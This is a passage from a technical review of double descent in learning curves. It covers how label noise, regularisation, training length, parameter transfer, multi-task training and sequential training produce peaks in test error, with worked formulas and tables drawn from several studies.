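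Xue and colleagues also simulated smaller samples with d = 100 and found the ascent for n between 0.5d and 4d. In the widest networks, with a weak penalty, the noise multiplier was 1.0 at n = 0.5d, about 50 at n = d, 1.0 at n = 2d and 0.33 at n = 4d. These are the multipliers for ridgeless linear regression, except at n = d, where the small penalty keeps the value finite. So a very wide linear network with a fixed penalty behaves like linear regression with no penalty. When the sample and the penalty were both small, the noise term peaked and then fell, with no final ascent.

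### How much noise it takes in trained networks

Xue and colleagues looked for the final ascent in two-layer networks on MNIST, in ResNet-34 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a large convolutional network on car photographs with real labelling mistakes. They measured bias and variance on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At low noise, the variance rose and then fell as width increased, as in earlier work. With enough noise, the variance then rose again, while the bias kept falling.

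The amount of noise needed varied a great deal, as these results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 show:

| Training images | Wrong labels | Weight penalty | Loss function | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20%, random | 0.0005 | squared error | no |
| 10,000 | 20%, random | 0.001 | squared error | yes |
| 10,000 | 60%, random | 0.001 | cross-entropy | no |
| 2,500 | 60%, random | 0.001 | cross-entropy | yes |
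| 50,000 | 40%, random | 0.0005 | cross-entropy | no |
| 50,000 | 30%, class-dependent | 0.0005 | cross-entropy | yes |

A smaller sample made the ascent more likely, as the theory predicts. The loss function seems to matter too. With 10,000 images and a penalty of 0.001, the ascent appeared at 20% noise with squared error, but not even at 60% with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

Class-dependent noise changes labels according to a fixed pattern, as when annotators confuse one type of animal with another. It was more harmful than random noise on CIFAR-10, probably because random errors are divided among many classes. If 40% of the labels for cats become random wrong ones, each of the nine other classes receives about 4%, and "cat" keeps 60%. If they all become "dog", "cat" leads by only 60% to 40%. The difference in harm was smaller on CIFAR-100, possibly because the class-dependent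 noise there was less skewed.

Xue and colleagues report that stronger weight penalties make the final ascent worse. The ascent is steeper with a stronger penalty because the dip before it is deeper. In the table of calculated errors, λ = 1 gives a lower best error than λ = 0.1, and a lower error at widths of 3d and above. The calculation therefore supports adjusting the penalty to the width rather than weakening it. If λ grows in proportion to the width, as νp/d, the error falls from 0.50 at p = d to 0.37 at 3d and 0.34 at 10d, with no ascent. This agrees with the earlier result that the best ridge penalty at each size removes the peak in linear regression.

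Training methods designed for wrong labels had a similar effect. One such method, ELR, discourages a network from moving away from its predictions from early in training. With ELR, the ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% random noise, whereas without it the ascent had not appeared even at 60% noise with a fifth of the data.

Another remedy is to train only a random fraction of a wide network's weights. In a linear model, this is equivalent to dividing λ by that fraction. In real networks, it gave a lower loss than tuning the weight penalty. On the car photographs, training an intermediate fraction gave the lowest loss when 30% or 70% of the labels were wrong.

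### Too little training, or too small a step

A 2026 study found a similar rise and explained it differently. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 ordinary MNIST digits. The test loss came down for a second time between about 50 and 1,000 hidden units, then rose again as the networks became wider. They suspected that the widest networks had not trained for long enough, so they retrained one with 5,000 hidden units. The training loss was zero to three decimal places in every run:

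| Learning rate | Epochs | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

They argue that gradient descent eventually finds a good solution among the many that fit the data, but approaches it extremely slowly once the training loss is near zero. The first three rows are consistent with this, but the last is not, at least if the runs differed only in the ways listed. When steps are small, how far gradient descent travels depends on the learning rate times the number of steps. A rate of 0.01 for 4,000 epochs and a rate of 0.001 for 40,000 epochs give the same product, yet the test losses differ by a factor of more than ten. The larger step therefore seems to lead to a different solution, rather than just reaching the same one sooner.

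Kim and colleagues also froze the random first layer of networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units and trained only the second layer. The training error was zero and the test error very large, which they take as evidence that good predictions require learned features. But with 4,000 training examples, the network with 4,000 hidden units is at the interpolation threshold of a random-features model, where a large test error is expected, as Belkin and colleagues had found on MNIST.

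Insufficient training can't explain the final ascent in the linear network of Xue and colleagues, because ridge regression solves for that network's weights exactly. It could still contribute to the ascent in their trained networks. In both studies, a weight penalty or learning rate that suits one width may not suit another. Tuning both at every width, with and without wrong labels, would show how much of the ascent remains.

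### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that larger networks kept their advantage even with very noisy labels. They trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, mostly addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks trained for 200,000 epochs on half of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. Liu and Lu made a chosen share of the training answers wrong by replacing each with a random number.

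The test error showed double descent across several optimisers, activation functions and noise levels. Once a network was large enough to fit all its training answers, making it larger usually improved its accuracy on new pairs and did not reduce it. The test loss also fell. With quadratic and GeLU activations, the accuracy reached a ceiling. Stronger weight decay moved this threshold to wider networks.

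Liu and Lu note one exception. A network that uses the same weights for both input numbers must give the same answer to 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. It then can't fit random errors that differ between the two, so the overparameterised regime never begins. The accuracy of such networks rose and fell irregularly with size, and choosing a good weight penalty could matter more than adding units.

These results do not contradict the final ascent, since the noise here is the mildest kind. The 80% of answers that are wrong are spread over 112 possibilities, so each wrong answer to a sum has a probability of only 0.7%, against 20% for the right one. Liu and Lu also tested only widths below 10,000, and an ascent could begin at larger widths.

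Liu and Lu also examined how a network can fit the errors and still learn the rule. In networks that learned addition, they found that each hidden unit's weights roughly followed a wave as the input number increased. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. Even after training on 80% wrong answers, the filtered network was almost perfect on new pairs, while a network built from the discarded frequencies still reproduced most of the wrong training answers. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but its output did not show this because it had also fit the errors.

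The filter works because the researchers already knew that the rule was periodic. When they instead picked out the most useful hidden units with a general score, accuracy improved much less, because the rule was spread over many units that also stored errors.

### Peaks over training time

Peaks over training time depend more on label noise than peaks over width do. Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks over training time in every setting with added label noise where they report checking for them, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found none in the settings with clean labels, including several that had a peak over width.

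*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites theoretical work on linear models in which label noise and unequal learning speeds together cause such a peak. For example, suppose a linear model has 100 strong input directions and 10 weak ones, with variances 100 times apart, and each group contributes a variance of 1 to the target. The model trains on 1,000 examples with label noise of variance 10. Once it is fully trained, noise adds about 0.01 to its error in each direction, for a total of 1 from the strong group and 0.1 from the weak group.

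When training has completed a fraction f of a group's fit, that group's error is (1 − f)² plus f² times its noise. The strong group's error falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the fit and returns to 1 at the end. The weak group's error also falls and then rises, but 100 times more slowly, and it ends at 0.1. The total error starts at 2, falls to about 1.5, rises to about 1.9 once the model has fitted the strong group's noise, and falls to 1.1 as the model learns the weak group. Without noise, each group's error is just (1 − f)², which only falls during training, so there is no peak.

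Deep networks also change their features as they train, so Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split a network into two parts and track each during training. The representation is all the layers before the last, which turn an image into a list of numbers. The readout is the last layer, which turns those numbers into a class. To judge the representation on its own, they fit a fresh linear classifier to it. If this classifier is more accurate than the network, the readout is making poor use of the representation.

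In Chou and colleagues' example with label noise, the fresh classifier was more accurate on correct labels than the network. While the network's test accuracy was falling, the fresh classifier stopped improving, and the classes became harder to separate after random projection to fewer dimensions. So both the representation and the readout were getting worse. Chou and colleagues also measured how well the similarities between images in the representation match the labels. As the test accuracy recovered, the similarities came to match the noisy training labels better than the clean ones. When they trained on clean labels, the peak and all of these warning signs disappeared.

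This explains the rise in error better than the later fall. If wrong labels increasingly control the updates to the readout, test error should keep rising, but it falls again. The arithmetic experiments suggest that the network may end up storing the errors in a way that interferes less with correct predictions. Chou and colleagues did not test this.

Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones in the first epochs of training, with every optimiser they tried. A three-layer network on MNIST did the same when each step used the whole training set. They suggest that wrongly labelled examples can produce a stronger training signal per example. This is the opposite of a common explanation for the success of early stopping, that networks learn typical examples first and memorise wrong labels later. But the finding concerns only the first epochs and their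 way of training, so it doesn't rule out an advantage from stopping before the network has fitted all the errors.

Early stopping removes many of the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues describe. But in at least one case, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, error still peaked at an intermediate width even when they stopped each network at its best epoch.

### Peaks without added noise

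Nakkiran and colleagues found several peaks without label noise. ResNets and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 had a peak over model size, as did transformers translating German into English and English into French. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer network had a peak with the Adam optimiser but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to images also had a prominent peak in their error on the altered images.

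These tasks are hard to learn from the amount of data available. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and the translation sets had at most 200,000 sentences. This fits the idea of effective noise, as do the results on 3s and 5s, a simple task that had no peak until some labels were wrong. A "clean" peak may also come partly from labelling mistakes in the original datasets.

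Scaling studies of large language models generally show no peaks, although the translation results might suggest that they would. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggested regularisation as a reason, and the definition of effective model complexity suggests another. A peak requires a model that comes close to fitting its whole training set. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times, and the next word is often impossible to predict with certainty, so their training loss stays well above zero. Their effective complexity then remains below the number of examples, and a larger model or longer training should keep helping. This explanation is an inference from the definition, and it would not apply to a model that made many passes over a small dataset.

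A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from training images, then generates new images by starting from pure noise. For each training example, the correct answer is the noise that was added. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same noisy picture, and the best possible prediction is the average of the noise across those combinations, so every training answer contains a random error by design.

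Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) looked for double descent in diffusion models in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. They trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small grey photographs of faces, and solved a random-features model exactly. They found only one interior peak over model size. In the random-features model, if each of n training images appears with m different noise patterns, the peak comes at a size proportional to nm instead of n. Typical training uses an m of about 2,000, which puts the peak far beyond ordinary model sizes.

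The test loss starts to rise much earlier, at a size proportional to n. After the peak it falls again, but only to a plateau above its earlier minimum. This resembles the final ascent in the networks of Xue and colleagues, where variance rises with width while bias falls. In the diffusion models, however, variance falls after the peak and bias grows, because a large model learns to reproduce its training images. Using more noise patterns per image does not prevent this, since it only makes the model better at recovering the same n images.

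Urfin and colleagues also found that regularisation removes both the peak and the plateau. Large models with the best ridge penalty (in the solvable model) or early stopping (in the trained networks) did better than unregularised models of any size. Urfin and colleagues mention separate work that found a peak over training time in the quality of the generated images, but not in the test loss.

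## Copying parameters from one task to another

People now usually train a deep network by taking one that has already learned another task (the source), keeping some or all of its parameters, and training the rest on the task they care about (the target). Transfer is positive if this lowers the error on the target task and negative if it raises it. Copied parameters also carry over the source model's errors, so the target's learning curve can have a peak that comes from the source task.

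### Two linear tasks

Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, studied this with two linear regressions. Both have d independent inputs of variance 1. The target task has true parameters β, and the source task has true parameters

θ = Hβ + η

Here H is a fixed matrix, and η adds an independent random difference of variance δ² to each parameter. If H is the identity and δ² is zero, the two tasks are the same. H can also replace each parameter with an average of its neighbours, which makes the source a blurred version of the target.

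The source model fits p₀ of its d parameters to n₀ examples with label noise of variance σ₀², and leaves the others at zero. The target model then copies t of the fitted values and never changes them. It fits p further parameters to its own n examples, and leaves the remaining d − p − t at zero. Both fits use the minimum-norm solution. The target's average error, this time including the noise in the test label, is

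(Z + σ² + C) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2

(Z + σ² + C) · (p − 1)/(p − n − 1) + (1 − n/p)F when p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite for the three values of p in between. Z is the sum of squares of the true parameters that the model leaves at zero, F is the same sum for the parameters it fits, and C is the average squared error of all the copied values together.

C adds to the effective noise, alongside the label noise, because the model subtracts the copied values' contribution from each label and fits what is left. If a copied value is off by 0.5, each label keeps an error of 0.5 times the corresponding input. That error is unrelated to the inputs the model is fitting, so it acts as noise. The inputs that the model ignores also add to the effective noise.

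The source task determines C. If H is the identity and p₀ is below n₀ − 1, the error per copied parameter is

C/t = δ² + (source signal in the inputs left out + σ₀²)/(n₀ − p₀ − 1)

The denominator reaches zero at the source's interpolation threshold. Past that threshold, the variance falls again, but the minimum-norm solution shrinks every source parameter to n₀/p₀ of its true value on average, which adds bias.

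### A surface with two ridges

Dar and Baraniuk's main experiments used d = 120 inputs, 50 source examples and 20 target examples. The squared true parameters of the target averaged 1, and the label noise had variance 3 in the source and 6 in the target. The table applies their formula to these settings, with H equal to the identity, δ² = 0.2 and t = 20 copied parameters, and averages over random choices of which parameters to copy, fit and leave out. Always predicting zero gives an error of 126.

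| Source parameters fitted, p₀ | Error at p = 10 | Error at p = 40 | Error at p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 417 | 364 | 215 |
| 45 | 1,193 | 1,118 | 675 |
| 80 | 270 | 221 | 128 |
| 120 | 232 | 184 | 105 |
| No copying (the 20 stay at zero) | 245 | 197 | 113 |

The error is infinite along the line p = 20, where the target model reaches its threshold, and along the line p₀ = 50, where the source model does. Dar and Baraniuk plotted the whole error surface and found a ridge at p = n whether or not the target copied any parameters, but a ridge at p₀ = n₀ only when t was above zero. A target model far from its own threshold can still have a large error if it copies from a source model near its threshold, as in the row for p₀ = 45.

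Label noise contributes little to the height of either ridge here. At p₀ = 45 the source model leaves out 75 inputs, which add 90 to its effective noise, while label noise adds 3. Removing all label noise from both tasks, including the test labels, would lower the error only from 1,118 to 1,075.

### Copying, fitting or leaving out

Copying a parameter is better than leaving it at zero if the copied value has a smaller average squared error than zero does. For a source model that fits all d parameters, and with H equal to the identity, this means

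δ² + σ₀²/(d − n₀ − 1) < average squared true parameter of the target

which in the experiment holds for δ² up to about 0.96. Dar and Baraniuk plotted the error against p for four degrees of relatedness, and 250 simulated runs matched the formula closely. For closely related tasks, each increase in t lowered the error. For unrelated tasks it made no difference, and for very different tasks it raised the error.

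Fitting a parameter instead of copying it increases p, so which works better depends on how close p is to the target's threshold. Suppose the target model has 5 fitted parameters and 10 more that could be fitted, copied or left at zero. In the setting of the table with p₀ = 120, fitting them takes p to 15, close to the threshold at n = 20, and gives an error of 527. Copying them gives 160 and leaving them at zero gives 164, so nearly all the advantage of copying comes from staying away from the threshold. This explains why Dar and Baraniuk found that copying could beat fitting in this range even when the tasks were quite different.

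The comparison reverses if fitting the extra parameters would take the model past its threshold. With 15 parameters already fitted and 15 to decide on, fitting gives an error of 319 and copying gives 505, because copying leaves the number of fitted parameters at p = 15.

When the model is past the threshold with or without copying, copying lowers the error only if the tasks are closely related and the number of fitted parameters, p, stays large. Fitting all 120 parameters gives an error of 107. Copying 20 and fitting 100 gives 105, but copying 80 and fitting 40 gives 145. In one of Dar and Baraniuk's own curves, for moderately related tasks, copying 48 parameters and fitting 70 matched the error of fitting 112.

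In this example, copying all 120 parameters and ignoring the target data gives the lowest error, 88. Twenty examples are too few to fit even a small group of parameters well, and freezing the copied parameters prevents the model from using those examples to make small corrections to all the parameters at once. Retraining every copied parameter allows such corrections, but the target model still inherits noise from the source in the directions its own examples don't cover. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) calculate this inherited noise in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*.

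The results behind these averages vary a lot with the particular choice of parameters. When only 30 of the 120 true parameters were nonzero, the best set of parameters to copy was sometimes different with many fitted parameters than with few. Dar and Baraniuk see this as a simple version of the trial and error that transfer between deep networks requires.

### Why a closer source can be worse

One of Dar and Baraniuk's more surprising results is that copying parameters from a less related task can be better. They set H to c times the identity, so the source's true parameters are c times the target's. Suppose d = 80, δ² = 0, and the source model fits 20 parameters to 50 examples with noise of variance 2. If the tasks are identical (c = 1), each copied value has an average squared error of 2.14, which is worse than the error of 1 from leaving it at zero. If the source's true parameters are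 half the target's (c = 0.5), the error is 0.84.

The half-size source has a bias of 0.25 per parameter, but its 60 ignored inputs also carry a quarter of the signal, so they disturb the fit much less. The variance falls from 2.14 to 0.59.

The half-size values do better mainly because they are smaller, which limits the damage from their noise, much as a ridge penalty does. This does not mean that unrelated tasks make better sources. Halving the values copied from the identical task would reduce their error from 2.14 to 0.78, which is lower than the half-size source's error. If each source's values are multiplied by the best constant for that source, the identical task still has the lower error, 0.68 against 0.70. It does worse only because the method copies its values without rescaling them.

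Past the source's threshold, the best source instead has larger true parameters, because the minimum-norm solution shrinks its estimates of them. Dar and Baraniuk derive the best factor by which to enlarge them, which is about 2.2 when the target copies 8 parameters from a source model with 120 parameters and 50 examples. The source's other true parameters should ideally be zero, since they only add variance.

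### When the relation between the tasks is known

Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, assume that the user knows H and can use it. Their target model copies nothing outright. It fits all d parameters b by minimising

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖Hb − θ̂‖²

where X holds the target inputs, y the target labels and θ̂ the source solution. This is ridge regression that pulls the parameters towards the source solution instead of towards zero. When H is a rotation, the best λ is σ² divided by the average squared error per parameter of θ̂ as a guess for the target. Ordinary ridge regression has the same rule, with zero as the guess. Transfer therefore beats the best ridge penalty exactly when the source solution is a better guess than zero, which gives the same condition as for copying, with |d − n₀| in place of d − n₀. The number of target examples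 and the noise in their labels don't appear in it.

The main experiment had 64 target examples and 128 source examples, with d varying. The error of the minimum-norm fit to the target data alone peaked at d = 64, as is usual in linear regression. The penalty removed that peak and, for related tasks, brought the error below that of the best ridge fit at most values of d. But a new peak appeared at d = 128, where the source model reaches its threshold.

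Source label noise is the only cause of the new peak, because the source model uses all d inputs. If the target's squared true parameters sum to 1 and the source noise has variance 0.1, transfer has a higher error than ridge regression for every d from 116 to 143, even when the tasks are identical. At d = 128 the error is infinite for any positive λ, so a finite error requires ignoring the source.

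The penalty also did poorly at large d when H was a blurring operation instead of a rotation. Dar and colleagues then worked out the best linear combination of the target labels and the source solution. This combination did much better at large d, but it requires knowing both H and how the true parameters vary.

### Training the source for the sake of the target

Neither of these studies puts a ridge penalty on the source model, so its noise goes straight into θ̂. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, asks which source penalty is best for the target. Hedges pulls the target model towards the source solution without any correction by H. He measures relatedness by the alignment ρ, the dot product of the two tasks' true parameters divided by the squared length of the source's. It is 1 for identical tasks and 0.8 if the target's parameters are 0.8 times the source's.

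With no penalty on either task, transfer helps when

ρ > ½ + σ₀²p/(2‖w₀‖²(p − n₀ − 1))

where w₀ holds the source's true parameters and p exceeds n₀. Take p = 500 and source noise a tenth as large as ‖w₀‖². With 250 source examples, the alignment has to be above 0.60. With 450, the source is near its threshold and the alignment has to be above 1.01, so transfer fails even between identical tasks.

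A source penalty reduces this noise, and Hedges proves that the best penalty for transfer is almost never the best one for the source task. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the source estimate is too large for the target and needs more shrinkage than is best for the source, while if ρ is above 1, it needs less. In a simulation with 500 parameters, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the source's best penalty at ρ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2.

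Small neural networks showed the same preference for stronger penalties. Hedges trained them on some classes and then retrained them on a small sample (5% or 10%) of the data for the others:

| Dataset | Source classes | Best weight decay for source | Best weight decay for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Round digits | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Five animals | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Computing and science | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

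Hedges tried weight decays only up to 0.01, so the best value for the two image datasets may be higher still. These networks had a fixed size, so the experiments don't show whether the stronger penalty also removes a peak.

### Learning several tasks together

One can also train a single model on the data from all the tasks at once. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2025), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, derived the exact error of the minimum-norm fit for linear tasks that share p independent inputs. If each task has the same number of examples, and N is the total, their result simplifies to

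(1 − N/p)B + (N/p)V(2 + N/(p − N − 1)) + σ²N/(p − N − 1)

when p ≥ N + 2. B is the average squared length of the tasks' true parameter vectors, and V is their average squared distance from their common mean. Noise in the test labels is excluded again.

The peak is at p = N, where the model can just fit the examples of all the tasks together. A linear model with a single task and all the relevant inputs has no peak without label noise. Here the factor N/(p − N − 1) also multiplies V, so disagreement between the tasks creates a peak even with clean labels. If the slope is 1 in one task and 1.2 in another, no single slope fits both, and the difference acts like label noise when the model's input doesn't identify the task.

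Banayeeanzade and colleagues simulated ten tasks with 50 examples each and true parameter vectors of length 1. In the "collaborative" version, every pair of vectors had a cosine of 0.92, which makes V about 0.07. With clean labels, the formula gives the joint model an error of 3.9 at p = 510, 0.51 at p = 700 and 0.96 at p = 10,000. Label noise of variance 0.09 raises the error at p = 510 to 8.9, so it accounts for a little more than half of the peak. Ten separate models, each trained on clean labels from its own task, have an average error of 0.90 at p = 510 and 0.93 at p = 700. With clean labels, joint training therefore almost halves the error at p = 700 but more than quadruples it at p = 510, near the threshold. The benefit fades at very large p because 500 examples then cover only a small share of the directions.

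They also report a "conflicting" version, in which joint training was worse than separate training. They describe every pair of tasks in it as nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.92. Ten vectors can't all be nearly opposite to one another, because at least one pair must have a cosine of −1/9 or higher, so the simulation must have used some other arrangement.

To test deep networks, the researchers split CIFAR-100, CUB-200 (photographs of birds) and ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions of objects) into ten tasks each. They trained three layers of varying width on top of fixed features from pretrained networks, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels switched at random. The jointly trained models had a strong peak in test loss even with no switched labels, and switching labels made it higher. In some of the same settings, the single-task models had a negligible peak. On CIFAR-100 with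 one output layer for all tasks, single-task models did much better than joint ones. Giving each task its own output layer largely fixed this.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that dissimilar tasks help cause the peak, which is plausible, particularly given the effect of separate output layers. But a joint model with a single output layer also has to distinguish ten times as many classes, which is harder even if the tasks don't conflict. A hard task can produce a peak on clean labels by itself, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

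### Freezing the layers of a deep network

The usual way to copy parameters in a deep network is to keep the early layers of a trained network unchanged, or "frozen", and train the later ones. Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022), in *Frozen Overparameterization*, did this with three image classifiers: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer with six blocks. The source networks trained for 4,000 epochs without added label noise, mostly on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The target networks trained for 8,000 epochs on far fewer examples from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), often with 20% of the labels wrong.

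Freezing more layers leaves fewer parameters to train, so it can take a network back across the interpolation threshold. The clearest case is the transformer on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. With only the output layers trainable, the network could not fit the target labels, and its test error was relatively low. Also unfreezing the last of its six blocks brought it to the threshold, where test error peaked. Unfreezing more blocks brought the error down again.

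How far the error fell depended on the size of the target set. With 640 images, a network with three trainable blocks did at least as well as one with only its output layers trainable. With 4,000 images, no network with more trainable blocks matched the one with only its output layers trainable. Training the whole network was not always the best of the settings that fitted every label. DenseNet showed a similar peak, but both networks can be frozen at only a few levels, so the evidence for the peak is one or two points per curve.

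A peak over training time was more likely when the target set was large and had wrong labels. With small target sets, training from scratch sometimes produced a peak where starting from the source network did not. Freezing many layers also removed the peak over training time, since the network never came close to fitting its labels. A larger source dataset often made the target network fit its labels more slowly, and sometimes lowered the peak. Dar and colleagues interpret this as a form of regularisation, because weight decay and data augmentation have similar effects.

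In these experiments, only the target data had wrong labels. The linear theory suggests that noisy source labels would add to the damage, but the experiments did not test this.

Whether a peak appeared without label noise depended on the architecture. ResNet-18 had a peak over training time only with label noise, either added or, in Food-101, already present in the dataset. DenseNet and the transformer had peaks on some clean target sets, including DenseNet with 640 images from CIFAR-10. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) agrees with the ResNet result. Its convolutional networks had no peak in test error with clean labels, but one appeared with 20% wrong labels and was larger with 60%.

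Dar and colleagues also compared two source tasks for the same target, a set of 40 classes from CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels. One source was 40 Tiny ImageNet classes they picked for their similarity to the target classes, and the other was the first 40 classes in Tiny ImageNet. With large target sets, the less related source did as well or better during parts of training. This happened with all three architectures, for example with 8,000 target images for the transformer and 4,000 for DenseNet.

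Dar and colleagues attribute this to timing. The two networks peak at different epochs, so the one with the better source can be at its peak when the other is already past its own. The ranking therefore depends on when training stops. In the linear case, by contrast, the closer source lost because its parameters were too large and noisy. The classes were also matched only approximately, since Dar and colleagues say they had to choose some of the matches fairly arbitrarily.

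### Autoencoders on noisy and shifted data

A model may also be used in a new setting without retraining, as when a laboratory applies it to measurements from another laboratory's equipment. Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, studied this with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. An autoencoder's input is also its training target, so noise in a training example acts as label noise too.

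Rahimi and colleagues prove that linear autoencoders have no double descent when the training examples span all the input dimensions. The best linear autoencoder projects its input onto the strongest directions in the training data, so it can't amplify noise.

Networks with nonlinear activations did show peaks. In the artificial data, each example was a random combination of a few hidden factors spread over 50 measurements. Some of the 5,000 training examples had added noise, while the test examples were clean. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 decibels, where the noise is about 30 times as strong as the signal, the test loss peaked as model size increased only when more than 20% of the training examples were noisy. As that share grew, the peak moved to larger networks because there was more noise to memorise. When the noise was only as strong as the signal, there was no peak even with 80%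 of the examples noisy.

More data could also hurt. With 70% noisy examples, training on 10,000 examples gave a higher test loss than training on 5,000 for a range of network sizes.

On real single-cell gene activity data, with 1,000 genes per cell and noise about 50 times as strong as the signal, the loss peaked twice as model size increased. Rahimi and colleagues report that the loss behaved similarly at both peaks, but they don't explain what causes the second. When no more than 20% of the cells were noisy, the largest models got worse again on the same data, a final ascent like the one in the networks of Xue and colleagues.

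Changing the data between training and testing had a similar effect without any added noise. In the artificial data, the researchers changed how the hidden factors map to measurements for the test examples only. Small changes produced no peak, but larger ones made the curve rise and then fall as model size increased. This is probably because the changed test examples lie partly outside the directions that the training data cover, where training does not determine what the network does.

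The gene data came in five batches from different laboratories and measurement methods, so training on some batches and testing on others created a real shift between training and test data. Test loss had peaks as model size increased, including two when the Wang batch was the test set. The largest networks reconstructed the new batches best and also mixed cells from different batches most thoroughly in their narrow layer. For anomaly detection on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smallest networks were best and medium-sized ones were worst, although the test loss had no peak.

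## Learning two tasks in sequence

A network trained on one task (A) can also continue training on a second (B), with every weight free to change. Its error then depends on the sample sizes of both tasks, n_A and n_B, and label noise in either task can produce a peak. Karakida and Akaho (2021) calculated this error for very wide networks in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*.

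The network is wide enough for the NTK to describe its training. It trains on each task without a penalty until it fits every label, and training on B uses none of the data from A. Both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution.

Training on B is then kernel regression on the difference between B's labels and the predictions of the network trained on A. If that network predicts 4 for an input whose label in B is 5, the second fit has to add 1 to the prediction. Gradient descent fits every example in B with the smallest possible change to the weights. The network therefore keeps its solution from A wherever the examples in B don't determine the answer.

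Such a network fits each output unit independently. If B introduces new classes with new output units, training on A neither helps nor harms performance on B. Karakida and Akaho therefore study tasks that share an output, such as when a second batch of data arrives for the same question.

### The error after both tasks

The targets of A and B are random combinations of the kernel's modes. For each mode, the coefficients of the two targets have correlation ρ, the target similarity. The targets are identical at ρ = 1, unrelated at ρ = 0 and opposite at ρ = −1. Each target has an average variance of ηᵢ² along mode i, where ηᵢ is the strength of the mode. With label noise of variance σ² in both tasks, the error on B is

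Σ [2(1 − ρ)(1 − aᵢ) + aᵢ²/(1 − γ_A)] · bᵢ²ηᵢ²/(1 − γ_B) + σ²[V + γ_B/(1 − γ_B)]

V = n_A Σ ηᵢ²aᵢ²bᵢ² / [κ_A²(1 − γ_A)(1 − γ_B)]

Here aᵢ is the fraction of mode i that training on A alone leaves unlearned, and bᵢ is the same fraction for B. The quantities κ and γ come from applying the single-task kernel formula to each sample size. The term γ_B/(1 − γ_B) is the usual noise multiplier for B, and V measures how much of the noise fitted during A remains after training on B.

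The formula becomes simple for M equally strong modes, with s_A = n_A/M and s_B = n_B/M both below 1. Then γ_B = s_B and every bᵢ is 1 − s_B. For identical targets of variance 1, the error reduces to

(1 − s_B)·R_A + σ²s_B/(1 − s_B)

where R_A = (1 − s_A) + σ²s_A/(1 − s_A) is the error after task A. The examples in B cover a share s_B of the directions, and there the second fit replaces whatever the network had learned. In the remaining directions the error from A stays.

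Suppose σ² = 0.2 and s_B = 0.5. Training on B alone gives an error of 0.7. Training on A first gives 0.55 if s_A = 0.5, but 1.15 if s_A = 0.9. A first task whose sample size is close to its own threshold therefore harms the second, even though both tasks have the same target. This result follows from Karakida and Akaho's formula, though they don't work out this case.

In general, starting from A helps only if R_A is below 1. At σ² = 0.2, this rules out every s_A between 0.8 and 1.2. The next table includes sample ratios above 1, where the n_B examples determine all M coefficients and the starting point no longer matters.

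| | No task A | s_A = 0.5 | s_A = 0.9 | s_A = 1.1 | s_A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task B | 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| s_B = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| s_B = 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 1.99 | 2 | 1.82 |
| s_B = 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s_B = 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The error surface has a ridge along s_B = 1 and another along s_A = 1, which ends where it meets the first. Both ridges are infinitely high with label noise and disappear without it.

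Karakida and Akaho derived their formula with the replica method, as Canatar and colleagues did, so it is not fully proved. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) independently calculated the error of sequential linear regression directly for Gaussian inputs. Their result agrees with Karakida and Akaho's for two identical tasks of equal size, in the limit of many inputs.

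### Two peaks from one growing model

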